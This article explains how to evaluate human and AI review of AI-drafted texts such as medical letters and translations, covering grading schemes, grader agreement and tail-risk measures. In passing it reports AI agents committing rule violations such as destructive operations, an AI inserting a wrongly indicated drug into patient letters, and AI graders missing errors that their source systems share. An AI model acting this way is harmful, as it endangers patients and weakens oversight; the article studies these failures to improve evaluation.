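Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Software can compute it from the draft and the reviewed output, which it already has, so nobody has to grade anything. Translation edit rate is a version that adjusts for length, and *CHORUS* (2026) describes it as an estimate of revision effort. Revision effort is useful for judging how much time the AI saves, but it doesn't measure how much harm the review prevented.

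Suppose a 500-word translated medicine leaflet has ten minor style errors and one critical error, a dose of "50 mg" that should be "5 mg". One reviewer fixes the style errors, changing 20 words, but misses the dose. Another corrects only the dose.

| Version | Words changed | Penalty | MQM score | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | – | 35 | 93 | 1 |
| Style fixed | 20 | 25 | 95 | 1 |
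| Dose fixed | 1 | 10 | 98 | 0 |

The reviewer who fixed the ten style faults scores 20 times higher on edit distance than the reviewer who fixed the wrong dose. The dose reviewer scores higher on MQM with a critical level, and only that reviewer's leaflet is safe to hand out. Without the critical level, the penalty would be 5 points for the wrong dose and 10 in total for the style faults, so the style reviewer would score higher on MQM too.

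Edit distance also can't distinguish a good edit from a bad one. It counts one changed word whether a reviewer corrects "50 mg" to "5 mg" or wrongly changes "5 mg" to "50 mg". An edit distance of zero may mean that the draft was perfect or that nobody read it.

In Pakull and colleagues' study, oncologists estimated how much effort each letter would take to fix. Their estimates correlated only moderately with the letter's severity-weighted errors (0.55, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Automatic scores for similarity to expert-written letters correlated even less with those errors. When the researchers added an example letter to the AI's instructions, its drafts came closer to the experts' wording, but the number with at least one critical error rose from 5 of 25 to 10 of 25. In some drafts, the AI had copied a drug from the example and recommended it for a patient for whom it was not indicated.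 The increase was not statistically significant, but the copied drugs show how a draft can become more dangerous even as it becomes more similar to an expert's letter.

### How well graders agree

Even professionals with the same instructions disagree a lot. On Chinese-to-English translations, the six graders in Freitag and colleagues' study gave average penalties from 3.5 to 6.3 per segment, despite similar workloads. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement of 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, which is still higher than when graders gave each translation a single overall mark.

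Graders disagree partly because they overlook some errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed their own earlier marks and added 30% to 41% more errors. A second pass by someone else found even more. But showing graders earlier marks can mislead them. When the researchers planted false major errors among the marks, graders left 13% of them unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other. If the aim is an independent opinion, the second grader should therefore work from a copy without the earlier marks.

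Graders agree more about serious errors than about small ones. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) found this for both people and AI, although overall agreement was mostly too low to support even tentative conclusions by the usual standard. The physicians in Aali and colleagues' study agreed much more, at 0.85 on the four risk levels, but the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors of every severity, so severe ones were common.

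A high agreement figure can be misleading when severe errors are rare. Pakull and colleagues report an agreement of 0.94 on critical errors, using Gwet's AC1, a coefficient designed for data in which most items have no error. If two graders each mark 30 of 1,000 paragraphs as critical, but only five are the same, they agree on 950 paragraphs, 945 of which neither marked as critical. AC1 is then 0.95, while Cohen's kappa is 0.14. Both graders marked only 9% of the 55 paragraphs that either called critical. Evaluators should also report this percentage, since it shows whether the graders are finding the same severe errors.

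Lommel and colleagues argue that disagreement over single sentences is inherent in language and that a stable quality score needs more than 200 sentences. A large sample makes an average more stable but doesn't settle whether a particular error is severe. A study of rare errors may depend on a few dozen decisions about severity.

When severe errors are rare, small grading mistakes can greatly distort the result. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 drafts have severe errors, and the reviewer rescues 60 of them and changes nothing else. Suppose graders miss 20% of severe errors and wrongly call 1% of other texts severe. They will count 179 severe errors before review (80 real and 99 false) and about 132 after it, so the reviewer seems to have removed 26% of severe errors instead of 60%. If graders also judge the two versions independently, about 98 harmless drafts that nobody changed will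 look like rescues, and another 98 will look like introduced errors.

Evaluators can avoid most of these false changes by giving identical texts the same grade. They can also have a second grader check everything the first calls severe. If the two make mistakes independently, this cuts false alarms from 99 to about one, but also cuts confirmed real errors from 80 to 64. A third person can settle the disagreements.

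### When the reviewer is also the expert

*Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* (Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian hospital study in which the treating physician grades the errors in an AI-written discharge document and decides whether the patient receives it. This may be reasonable for testing the AI's drafts, which is the study's purpose, but it could not test the physician's review. Any error the physician overlooked would also be missing from the error count, so the rescue rate would look close to perfect.

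The graders should therefore be experts other than the reviewer, and they should not treat the reviewer's version as the answer key. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Their standard was stricter than clinical practice, which allows short notes to leave some things out, but they concluded that the transcript was a safer answer key than the note.

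A transcript can show what the patient said but not always which treatment is right, so evaluators also need a panel. Aali and colleagues used the majority view for the 90 texts that more than one physician had graded. A majority vote is risky for severe errors because two graders may outvote the only one who noticed the danger. It is safer to discuss any text that even one grader calls severe. The reviewer may also know something the panel doesn't, for instance from examining the patient. Reviewers can record such facts when they make an edit, so the panel can see them alongside both versions.

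### AI graders

AI graders are much cheaper than experts, and they are better at separating safe texts from unsafe ones than at assigning exact levels. Aali and colleagues tested ten models against physicians using the F1 score, which combines how many errors a grader finds with how often the errors it flags are real. Without special training, the models averaged 37% at assigning the four levels and 66% at separating safe from unsafe texts. With training, they reached 51% and 83%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

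Studies disagree about whether AI graders are too lenient. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of AI graders came within one level of clinicians 79% to 93% of the time and tended to be stricter where they differed. But one level can separate a severe error from a harmless one, and agreement was lowest on clinical safety. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that all four of its AI graders were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on a sample of 50 answers. Combining more AI graders did not bring the grades closer to the clinicians' grades.

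AI graders, like AI reviewers, can share blind spots with the system they check. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns of this when the grader and the system come from the same model family. Almaghout and colleagues found a blind spot common to all four models they used as graders. About 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. Both the human graders and the models were instructed to give these zero, but only the humans did, and the models gave them high scores.

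AI graders also need to see the evidence. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in the work of AI agents that use patient records. AI graders that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct cases as faulty. They were more reliable when they had access to the clinical evidence, and the graders and a rule-based checker that used the full record together caught 97% of the planted errors.

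Even a fairly accurate AI grader raises mostly false alarms when severe errors are rare. In Aali and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 84% of unsafe texts and passed 86% of safe ones. At those rates, it would flag about 1,460 of the 10,000 drafts in the example, but only 84 of those would contain severe errors. Having experts grade only the flagged drafts would cost far less than having them grade all 10,000, but they would see none of the other 16 severe errors unless they also checked some of the drafts the AI passed.

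## Measures that give weight to the worst errors

After graders assign a loss to every draft and every reviewed output, the evaluator has to summarize thousands of losses in a few numbers. The available measures differ in how much weight they give the largest losses. The table applies them to the three invented reviewers. A polishes ordinary drafts, B fixes 60 of the 100 drafts with severe errors, and C fixes the same 60 but spoils 20 good drafts. Lower values are better in every row.

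| Measure | No review | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 5.95 | 4.96 | 5.38 | 5.57 |
| Severe-error rate | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Severity-weighted total (severe error = 500) | 99,500 | 89,600 | 69,800 | 79,700 |
| Mean squared loss | 124.75 | 115.84 | 64.90 | 84.85 |
| Expected shortfall (worst 1%) | 100 | 100 | 43 | 62 |
| Tilted loss (t = 0.05) | 20.3 | 19.8 | 12.5 | 15.5 |

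Every measure except the mean ranks B first and C second. These measures agree partly because of the settings in brackets. Other settings would rank A first or make the four columns nearly equal.

### Severe-error rate

The simplest measure is the share of outputs at or above the harm threshold T:

severe-error rate = (number of outputs with loss ≥ T) / N

Here N is the number of outputs. The rate is easy to understand, and using it doesn't require deciding how much worse a severe error is than a small one. The evaluator should report N with the rate, because a low rate can still mean many errors. At a billion outputs a day, a rate of one in a million means a thousand severe errors a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that rare worst-case behaviour will occur when people query models billions of times a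 day.

The rate depends only on which side of the threshold each output falls. If the threshold is 50, cutting a loss from 51 to 49 removes a severe error, but cutting one from 1,000 to 60 doesn't change the rate. A's 9,900 small improvements don't change it either.

### Severity-weighted total

A severity-weighted total gives each severity level a weight:

total = sum over levels of (number of outputs at that level × weight of that level)

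The MQM penalty for translations is a total of this kind. If the weights are the original losses, dividing the total by N gives the mean loss again. A has the lowest total when a severe error has a weight of 100, and B has the lowest when the weight is 500. If the weights are proportional to harm, the total measures the outputs' combined harm. Otherwise, the ranking can be wrong, and readers can't tell this from the total alone.

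Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use severity weights to score how safely AI agents carry out tasks. An AI judge looks for violations of set rules, such as a ban on destructive operations, and grades them low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). Each task counts by its worst violation. The score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity in those tasks)

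Four low-severity violations therefore count as much as one high-severity violation, a much smaller ratio than in the translation schemes. An agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks and is otherwise faultless scores 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as breaking a hard constraint, because averaging it with other qualities would let good results elsewhere hide such an agent's failures. But the safety score is also an average over tasks, so it can still hide a rare catastrophe unless someone sets a very strict limit.

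### Squared and higher-power loss

Squaring the losses before averaging them gives large ones more weight:

mean squared loss = (1/N) × Σ Lᵢ²

Lᵢ is the loss of output i. Squaring makes a loss of 100 count 400 times as much as a loss of 5, instead of 20 times. A reduces the mean squared loss by 7%, C by 32% and B by 48%. The measure needs no threshold, and any reduction in an output's loss lowers it. It also equals the variance of the losses plus the square of their mean, so if two reviewers have the same mean loss, the one whose outputs vary less in quality scores better.

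If Lᵢᵖ replaces Lᵢ², a higher p gives more weight to the largest losses. In the example, B overtakes A when p reaches about 1.24. At p = 3, A's improvements reduce the measure by only 0.6%.

However, nobody chose the ratio of 400, which follows from the arithmetic, and the result is in squared points, which have no everyday meaning. Squaring also magnifies grading mistakes, since an error graded 200 instead of 100 counts four times as much. The ranking even depends on where the scale has its zero, so squaring makes sense only if zero means no harm. If every loss were 100 points higher, the differences between outputs would be the same, but A would beat B, with 11,108 against 11,141.

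### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall, also called conditional value-at-risk or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst outputs, taken as a fixed share of the total, such as 1%. For 10,000 outputs, that is the worst 100. After B's review, 40 of these have a loss of 100 and 60 have a loss of 5, so the average is (40 × 100 + 60 × 5) / 100 = 43.

The measure comes from finance, where it is an alternative to value-at-risk (VaR), the smallest loss in the tail. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, object that VaR is "indifferent of how serious the losses beyond that threshold actually are". In the example, the smallest loss in the worst 2% of outputs is 5 without review, 4 with A and 5 with B or C. VaR would therefore rank A first even if a severe error had a loss of a million.

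Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to compute expected shortfall without finding the tail first. If α is the tail share, it is the smallest value that the following expression can take as c varies:

c + (1 / (αN)) × Σ max(Lᵢ − c, 0)

For B, the best c is 5. The 40 remaining severe errors each exceed it by 95 points, which gives 5 + 40 × 95 / 100 = 43. The formula was meant for choosing investments, but Rockafellar and Uryasev note that it also works outside finance.

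Graded losses need care because many outputs have the same loss. B's worst 100 outputs include 60 of the 9,960 outputs that share a loss of 5, and it doesn't matter which 60. Averaging every output at or above the cutoff of 5 would include all 10,000 outputs and give 5.38, the ordinary mean. Acerbi and Tasche avoid this by sorting the losses and averaging exactly the chosen share. In their first paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed a smooth distribution of losses, and their later *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* covers losses that take only a few values.

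Expected shortfall depends only on the tail, so very different distributions get the same value if their tails match. *Problem-driven scenario generation* (2015) uses this property. It is also why A scores 100, the same as no review, even though A improves 99% of the drafts. Judging only the extreme cases can also reward needless alarms, a problem that forecasters address with special scoring rules.

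The result also depends on the tail share. B beats A for any share between 0.4% and 58%. But if the tail is the worst 0.1%, it contains only 10 outputs, all of them severe errors under every reviewer, so all four columns show 100 and the result doesn't reflect B's 60 rescues. The evaluator should therefore set the share before the study and make it larger than the expected share of severe errors.

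A large tail share can create a different problem. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove that when failures are rarer than the tail share, expected shortfall moves exactly with the mean. In terms of losses, suppose that all outputs have the same lowest loss m, except for a share no larger than α. Then

expected shortfall = (mean loss − (1 − α) × m) / α

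In three cases (no review, B and C), m is 5 and α is 0.01, so the formula turns their means of 5.95, 5.38 and 5.57 into 100, 43 and 62. For these three, expected shortfall gives the same information as the mean, on a larger scale. A differs only because expected shortfall excludes A's small improvements to ordinary drafts. If every ordinary draft were already perfect, the two measures would always give the same ranking.

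Bourigault and colleagues found this situation in systems where a language model answers a question and then reviews its own answer. They asked which steps to test most to estimate the tail accurately. On questions about financial reports, where failures were rare, a plan based on the mean and one based on the tail typically selected almost the same steps, and the mean-based plan gave more accurate estimates in 15 of 16 settings. On exam questions with more frequent failures, scored so that confident mistakes earned almost nothing, the tail-based plan was more accurate in 23 of 24. Models did the reviewing in these tests, and the plans were for estimating the tail instead of ranking reviewers, but the same mathematics applies to human review.

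Expected shortfall may also matter less in practice than its advocates suggest. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used AI judges to score 11 language models for social harm on 901 sensitive prompts, with the average over the worst 5% as the main measure. Models that did badly on average tended to do badly in the tail too. Ranking them by the mean or by the tail gives the same order except for one swap between neighbours, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose tail scores are 3.50 and 3.78. *SHARP* reports that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but its results show a much closer match between the two measures. The riskiest model scores about 14 times as high as the safest on the mean and five times as high on the tail. Reviewers may be less consistent, since someone can be careful about wording and careless about doses, but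 the SHARP data cannot settle that.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the mean, VaR and expected shortfall as weighted averages of losses ranked by size. The mean gives every loss equal weight, VaR puts all the weight on the loss at one rank, and expected shortfall spreads it evenly over the worst losses. Squared loss weights an output by the size of its loss rather than by its rank.

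### Exponentially tilted loss

The tilted loss also weights outputs by the size of their loss, but its weights grow exponentially. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, define it as

tilted loss = (1/t) × log[(1/N) × Σ exp(t × Lᵢ)]

To compute the tilted loss, one multiplies each loss by the tilt t, takes the exponential, averages the results, takes the natural logarithm and divides by t. The tilted loss approaches the mean loss as t approaches 0 and the largest single loss as t grows.

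With t = 0.05 and no review, an ordinary draft contributes exp(0.25), or about 1.28, and a severe error contributes exp(5), or about 148. The average is 0.99 × 1.28 + 0.01 × 148 = 2.76. Its logarithm is about 1.01, and dividing by 0.05 gives 20.3.

Li and colleagues developed the measure for training models, where a positive tilt gives more weight to the examples the model gets most wrong. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) traces the idea to the entropic risk function in a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson. For small tilts, the tilted loss is roughly the mean plus a penalty for variance. It uses every output and has no sharp cutoff. Unlike squared loss, it does not depend on where the scale has its zero, because adding 100 to every loss adds 100 to the result.

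Few people could say what tilt they want. The right value depends on the units, so a scale from 0 to 10 needs ten times the tilt of a scale from 0 to 100. In the example, A beats B if t is below about 0.011. At t = 1, the four columns are 95.4, 95.4, 94.5 and 94.9, and the values barely reflect B's rescues. The measure also depends heavily on individual grades. At t = 0.05, one output with a loss of 200 adds as much to the sum as 148 outputs with a loss of 100, so a single grader's mistake could decide the comparison.

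Squared and tilted losses therefore have few advantages for most evaluations of review. They give severe errors more weight, but people affected by the outputs would find it hard to discuss how much more. The severe-error rate and expected shortfall are easier to explain, and a severity-weighted total makes the disputed weight explicit.

### The break-even weight

Evaluators can also leave the weight open and calculate how large it would have to be to change the decision. Let w be the loss from a severe error. Setting B's saving of 60(w − 5) points equal to A's 9,900 gives w = 5 + 165 = 170, the tie found earlier. C also loses 20(w − 5) on the spoiled drafts, so C draws level with A only when 40(w − 5) = 9,900, or w = 252.5. In general, when one reviewer improves ordinary outputs and the other prevents severe errors,

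break-even weight = ordinary loss + (points saved on ordinary outputs) / (rescues − introduced errors)

If a reviewer introduces at least as many severe errors as they fix, no weight on severe errors will make them score better than A. The weight also doesn't change the ranking of two reviewers if one is better on both ordinary outputs and severe errors.

The choice between A and B depends on whether preventing one severe error is worth giving up 165 one-point improvements. For C the figure is 247.5, so each introduced error makes C harder to justify. A manager who thinks a severe error is worth 300 points and a safety officer who thinks it is worth 5,000 can both choose B over A without agreeing on the figure. If the manager's figure is 100, the manager would choose A, and both would know that they disagree about how much weight a severe error deserves.

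Published severity scales produce different rankings of A and B. If an ordinary draft, with its loss of 5, stands for one minor error, B breaks even with A when a critical error counts as 34 minor ones. A would rank higher under the translation schemes that count a critical error as 25 or 30 minor ones, and B would rank higher under the older MQM advice, which counts it as 100. None of these ratios came from measurements of harm, so choosing a standard scale would not make the ranking more objective.

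The break-even weight can be no more precise than the count of rescues, which is often small. It also treats all severe errors alike. If they vary in severity, w is the average loss of the errors that the reviewer removed, and a reviewer who catches only the mildest ones needs a higher weight to justify their work. With several severity levels, the result is a set of weights instead of one number. Even so, evaluators should report the break-even weight whenever people disagree about how bad severe errors are, since it shows whether the disagreement affects the choice.

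### Is expected harm enough?

People who agree on the weight may still disagree about whether to add further caution. The argument for using only expected harm is that a correct loss already includes everything bad about a severe error, such as the injury, the lawsuit and the loss of trust, so giving the tail extra weight would count the same harm twice. If the losses in the example were correct measures of harm, minimizing squared loss would put sparing one person a harm of 100 ahead of sparing 399 people a harm of 5 each, a total of 1,995. Expected shortfall can be even more extreme, because it excludes harms outside the tail however many people suffer them. On this view, tail weighting is useful only to compensate for a bad scale, and it would be better to fix the scale.

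This view is more convincing when an organisation reviews many separate outputs, because the total harm is then fairly predictable. If each of B's 10,000 outputs independently has a 0.4% chance of a severe error, the expected number of severe errors is 40, and the actual number will usually be within about 12 of that. The organisation therefore has little reason to fear a result far worse than the average.

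Advocates of extra caution reply that good results elsewhere do not offset some harms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that when losses have a long tail, the tail is what matters and the mean does not summarise it. It cites nuclear regulators, who require backup systems and continuous checks of their assumptions rather than judging safety by expected outcomes. A discussion paper from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW) notes that many people consider it inappropriate to multiply frequency by consequence for rare events with very high damage. These examples show that societies often demand extra caution, but not that they are right to do so. They also concern disasters larger than any harm a badly drafted visit note could cause.

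Irreversibility is one reason for caution, and it justifies giving an error a higher loss. Deleting a database that has no backup, for example, is worse than deleting one that an engineer can restore in an hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI agents act directly in the world, so their failures could cause harm before anyone can intervene. Once the loss accounts for irreversibility, the expected harm does too.

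Correlated errors are harder to handle because the measures in the table are all calculated one output at a time, so they can't distinguish correlated errors from independent ones. Suppose that B's 10,000 reviewed outputs all depend on the same template, and that there is a 0.4% chance of a fault that ruins all of them and that neither the AI nor the reviewer notices. The expected number of severe errors is still 40. For an output picked at random, the mean loss is still 5.38 and the expected shortfall 43. But the total loss in the worst 1% of such batches averages roughly 55,000 points if the errors are independent, and 430,000 if they all come from the template.

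Whether errors occur together matters if harm grows faster than the number of errors. A hospital might cope with 40 wrong doses spread over a year but not with 10,000 in one day. When harm grows this way, the evaluator should define the loss for a whole batch, such as a day's outputs or all outputs from one software version, and can then compute either the expected loss or the expected shortfall over batches. There is little evidence about how often errors occur together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses correlated failures among interacting AI agents but says that evidence from deployed systems remains limited.

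After these adjustments, some disagreement about values remains. One person may accept a slightly higher expected harm to make a catastrophe less likely, and another may not. Governments have not settled this either. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, Dutch limits for industrial hazards give extra weight to accidents with many deaths, whereas cost-benefit analyses for Dutch flood defences value every death equally. Under the industrial limits, an accident that could kill 100 people must be less than a tenth as likely as one that could kill 10. In the flood analyses, a flood that could kill 100 people counts the same as one that could kill 10 if it is a tenth as likely.

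Someone who believes that expected harm is a sufficient measure should use a severity-weighted total with carefully chosen weights, and report the break-even weight because the weights will be uncertain. Someone who wants extra caution should set a limit on the severe-error rate or expected shortfall, then choose the reviewer with the lowest mean loss among those within it. Abhishek and colleagues propose such a limit for choosing between models. A limit is easier to justify than a squared or tilted loss because people can discuss how much risk they will accept.

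Expected harm seems sufficient for most review of separate, correctable outputs, such as routine letters, provided that evaluators set the weights honestly. The case for a limit is stronger when one fault could affect many outputs at once, or when evaluators know so little about the worst errors that any weight would be a guess. In either case, they should publish the number of outputs at each severity level so that readers can apply their own measure. Paté-Cornell (2025) similarly describes risk by the whole probability distribution of outcomes.

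### The worst 1% before and after review are different outputs

With B as reviewer, expected shortfall falls from 100 to 43. The evaluator picks the worst 1% again after review, and the new group contains different outputs, so the 57-point drop does not measure how much less harmful the original worst drafts became on average.

The same problem arises in trials of medicines and policies. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) explains that comparing the worst-off 10% of people under a treatment with the worst-off 10% without it does not show how the treatment affected any particular 10% of people. Similarly, *Causal Inference on Distribution Functions* (2021) warns that the difference between two quantiles is generally not a quantile of the individual effects.

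Three calculations on the running example show the difference:

| Average over | No review | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst 1% of drafts, scored after review | 100 | 100 | 43 | 43 |
| The worst 1% of reviewed outputs | 100 | 100 | 43 | 62 |
| The worst 1% of changes in loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | +19 |

B and C each rescued 60 of the 100 drafts that were dangerous to begin with. C's expected shortfall is 19 points higher because its worst outputs include 20 that were harmless before C edited them. Those 20 each became 95 points worse, and dividing the total of 1,900 points by the 100 outputs that got worse or stayed the same gives the 19 in the last row.

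In an extreme case, a reviewer could fix all 100 dangerous drafts and make 100 harmless ones dangerous. Every number in the first table of this section would be the same as without review, so an evaluator who looked only at those numbers would conclude that the reviewer had done nothing, even though 200 people would have received something quite different.

In most trials, researchers cannot follow individuals in this way because each person either receives the treatment or does not. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024) examines whether a policy helps "many by a little" or "a few by a lot", and notes that an average effect cannot show which. Its analysis of five microcredit experiments could only set lower limits on the share of households that would have been better off without the loan. The limit was 2.8% in one study and 26.0% in another.

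Evaluators of human review have the advantage of seeing each item before and after review, so they can calculate every change in loss directly. They lose this advantage if they have only some tasks reviewed and compare only the totals for the reviewed and unreviewed groups.

Following the worst drafts through review can overstate how much reviewers help. Graders sometimes mark a harmless draft too harshly, which makes it more likely to end up in the worst 1%. If someone grades it again after review, it will tend to look better even if the reviewer changed nothing. Always giving identical texts the same grade doesn't fully solve this, because a trivial edit can still appear to have fixed a serious error. The second grader therefore has to do their check before the evaluator selects which drafts to follow.

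Which comparison to use depends on the question. An organisation that wants to know how much harm its outputs do should compare the whole set of outputs before and after review, and does not need to know which items improved. Kallus objects that this takes the policymaker's point of view and overlooks the individuals whom a change makes worse off. A fall in the total number of severe errors does not help a patient whose correct dose was changed to a wrong one.

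## Counting the errors reviewers introduce as well as those they catch

To count rescues and introduced errors together, an evaluator can build a table with a row for each severity level before review and a column for each level after it. Every item goes in the cell that matches its two grades. In this invented table of 10,000 items, major and critical errors count as severe:

| Before review | None after | Minor after | Major after | Critical after | Total |
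|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,960 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 8,000 |
| Minor | 900 | 990 | 8 | 2 | 1,900 |
| Major | 25 | 17 | 26 | 2 | 70 |
| Critical | 10 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 30 |
| Total | 8,895 | 1,045 | 47 | 13 | 10,000 |

The main results are:

rescue rate = (25 + 17 + 10 + 8) / 100 = 60%

introduced-error rate = (8 + 2 + 8 + 2) / 9,900 = 0.2%

net change = 20 introduced − 60 rescued = −40

The introduced errors look negligible if one compares 0.2% with 60%, but they cancel a third of the rescues. The two rates have different denominators, because far more drafts are sound than severely wrong. If p is the share of drafts with a severe error, review lowers the total only when

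introduced-error rate < rescue rate × p / (1 − p)

Here the limit is 0.61%, or one sound draft in 165. Suppose a better AI makes severe errors in only 0.1% of drafts and the reviewer's two rates stay the same. The reviewer would then rescue 6 drafts and spoil 20, so review would go from helping to doing harm.

In five of the 40 drafts that stayed severe, a critical error became a major one, which is an improvement but doesn't count as a rescue. In others, the reviewer may have replaced the original error with an equally severe one, which counts as an introduced error but doesn't change the total. Grades alone can't identify these replacements, so graders should also record which error each version contains, and evaluators should report the replacements separately.

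### Rescues by accident

A reviewer can fix errors without any ability to spot them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drafts have severe errors, and a reviewer replaces 20% of all drafts at random. Suppose also that 10% of the replacements are severely wrong. On average, the reviewer replaces 20 of the 100 drafts with severe errors, and 18 of those replacements are sound. But the reviewer also replaces 1,980 of the 9,900 sound drafts, and 198 of those replacements are severely wrong.

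| Before review | Severe after | Not severe after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| Not severe | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 280 | 9,720 | 10,000 |

A report that mentioned only the 18 rescues would make this reviewer look mildly useful, even though severe errors nearly tripled. If the reviewer replaced every draft, the rescue rate would rise to 90%, but the number of severe errors would rise to 1,000. Replacing drafts at random reduces severe errors only if the replacements are severely wrong less often than the drafts.

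Real reviewers are more selective, but false alarms can still outnumber catches when errors are rare. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, experts checking the 10,000 drafts would object to 44 of the 100 severe errors and to 990 sound drafts. If they replaced everything they objected to, and 10% of their replacements were severely wrong, they would rescue about 40 drafts and spoil 99. They would rescue as many as they spoiled if about 4% of their replacements were severely wrong. A reviewer who looks again before changing anything would do less damage.

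Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked the outcome of every objection, using AI models as both solver and reviewer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewer, either Gemini itself or gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, then accepted each solution or rejected it with a critique. Gemini revised each rejected solution once.

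| | Gemini as reviewer | gpt-oss-20b as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 |
| Right answers rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 9 | 12 |
| Wrong answers replaced by other wrong ones | 23 | 12 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 0 |
| Final score | 58 | 64 |

Gemini caught more errors but corrected fewer. It ignored 15 of its own 18 mistaken objections, and the three it acted on each turned a right answer wrong. An author who acted on more of the same objections would have done worse, so evaluators should record objections as well as changes. The test was small, and the difference between 58 and 64 is not statistically significant, although the rise from 52 to 64 is.

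The balance between errors corrected and errors introduced varies by model. In *SIRIS* (2026), which tests whether models can tell when a simulator's errors matter, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 of its own choices on review and made 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15.

More detailed feedback can increase both the errors corrected and the errors introduced. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* gave a clinical AI different kinds of feedback after its first error in 150 cases, then let it continue. A correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason resolved 73.6% of the errors, compared with 24.8% for a bare instruction to reconsider. But new, potentially unsafe elements followed 30.2% of the detailed corrections and 19.7% of the bare rejections. Some of these may have been unrelated to the feedback, since the AI still had other decisions to make.

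### The forecaster's dilemma

The rescue rate can mislead because it covers only drafts that had a severe error. Forecasters have long faced the same problem. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a trial over the failure to warn the public. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

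They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it. Another always forecasts the long-run average. An "extremist" knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 to it. Lower scores are better:

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
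|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but scores best on the extreme cases. Judging only those cases can also make an honest forecaster look bad. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, after which people ask whether anyone had predicted it. Even a well-calibrated forecast will look too low on days chosen because the shop sold out.

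Lerch and colleagues explain that evaluators can safely group cases by what the forecaster predicted but not by what happened. The equivalent for review is to group drafts by what the reviewer did. Of the 2,000 drafts that the random reviewer replaced, 18 became safe and 198 became dangerous, so the reviewer introduced far more dangerous errors than it removed. The evaluator still needs the full table, because the replaced drafts don't include the errors that the reviewer never touched.

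### Threshold-weighted scores

Giving extreme outcomes more weight in an ordinary score doesn't solve the dilemma. As Lerch and colleagues recount, Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011 that such weighting makes exaggeration the best strategy. They proposed putting the weight on the levels that the forecast covers instead of on the outcome. Their threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score is

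twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) can be 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. As *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds* (2024) explains, this gives the same score as moving every forecast and outcome below the threshold up to it and then applying the unweighted score. Differences between outcomes below the threshold no longer matter, but a false alarm still worsens the score.

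Suppose it rains 70 mm on 5% of days and 20 mm on the rest, and the threshold is 50 mm. A forecaster assigns probability q to 70 mm. Only the range from 50 to 70 mm affects the score, which is 20(1 − q)² on a 70 mm day and 20q² on any other day.

| Forecast | Score on extreme days | Score on other days | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% (honest) | 18.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Always 100% | 0 | 20 | 19 |
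| Always 0% | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |

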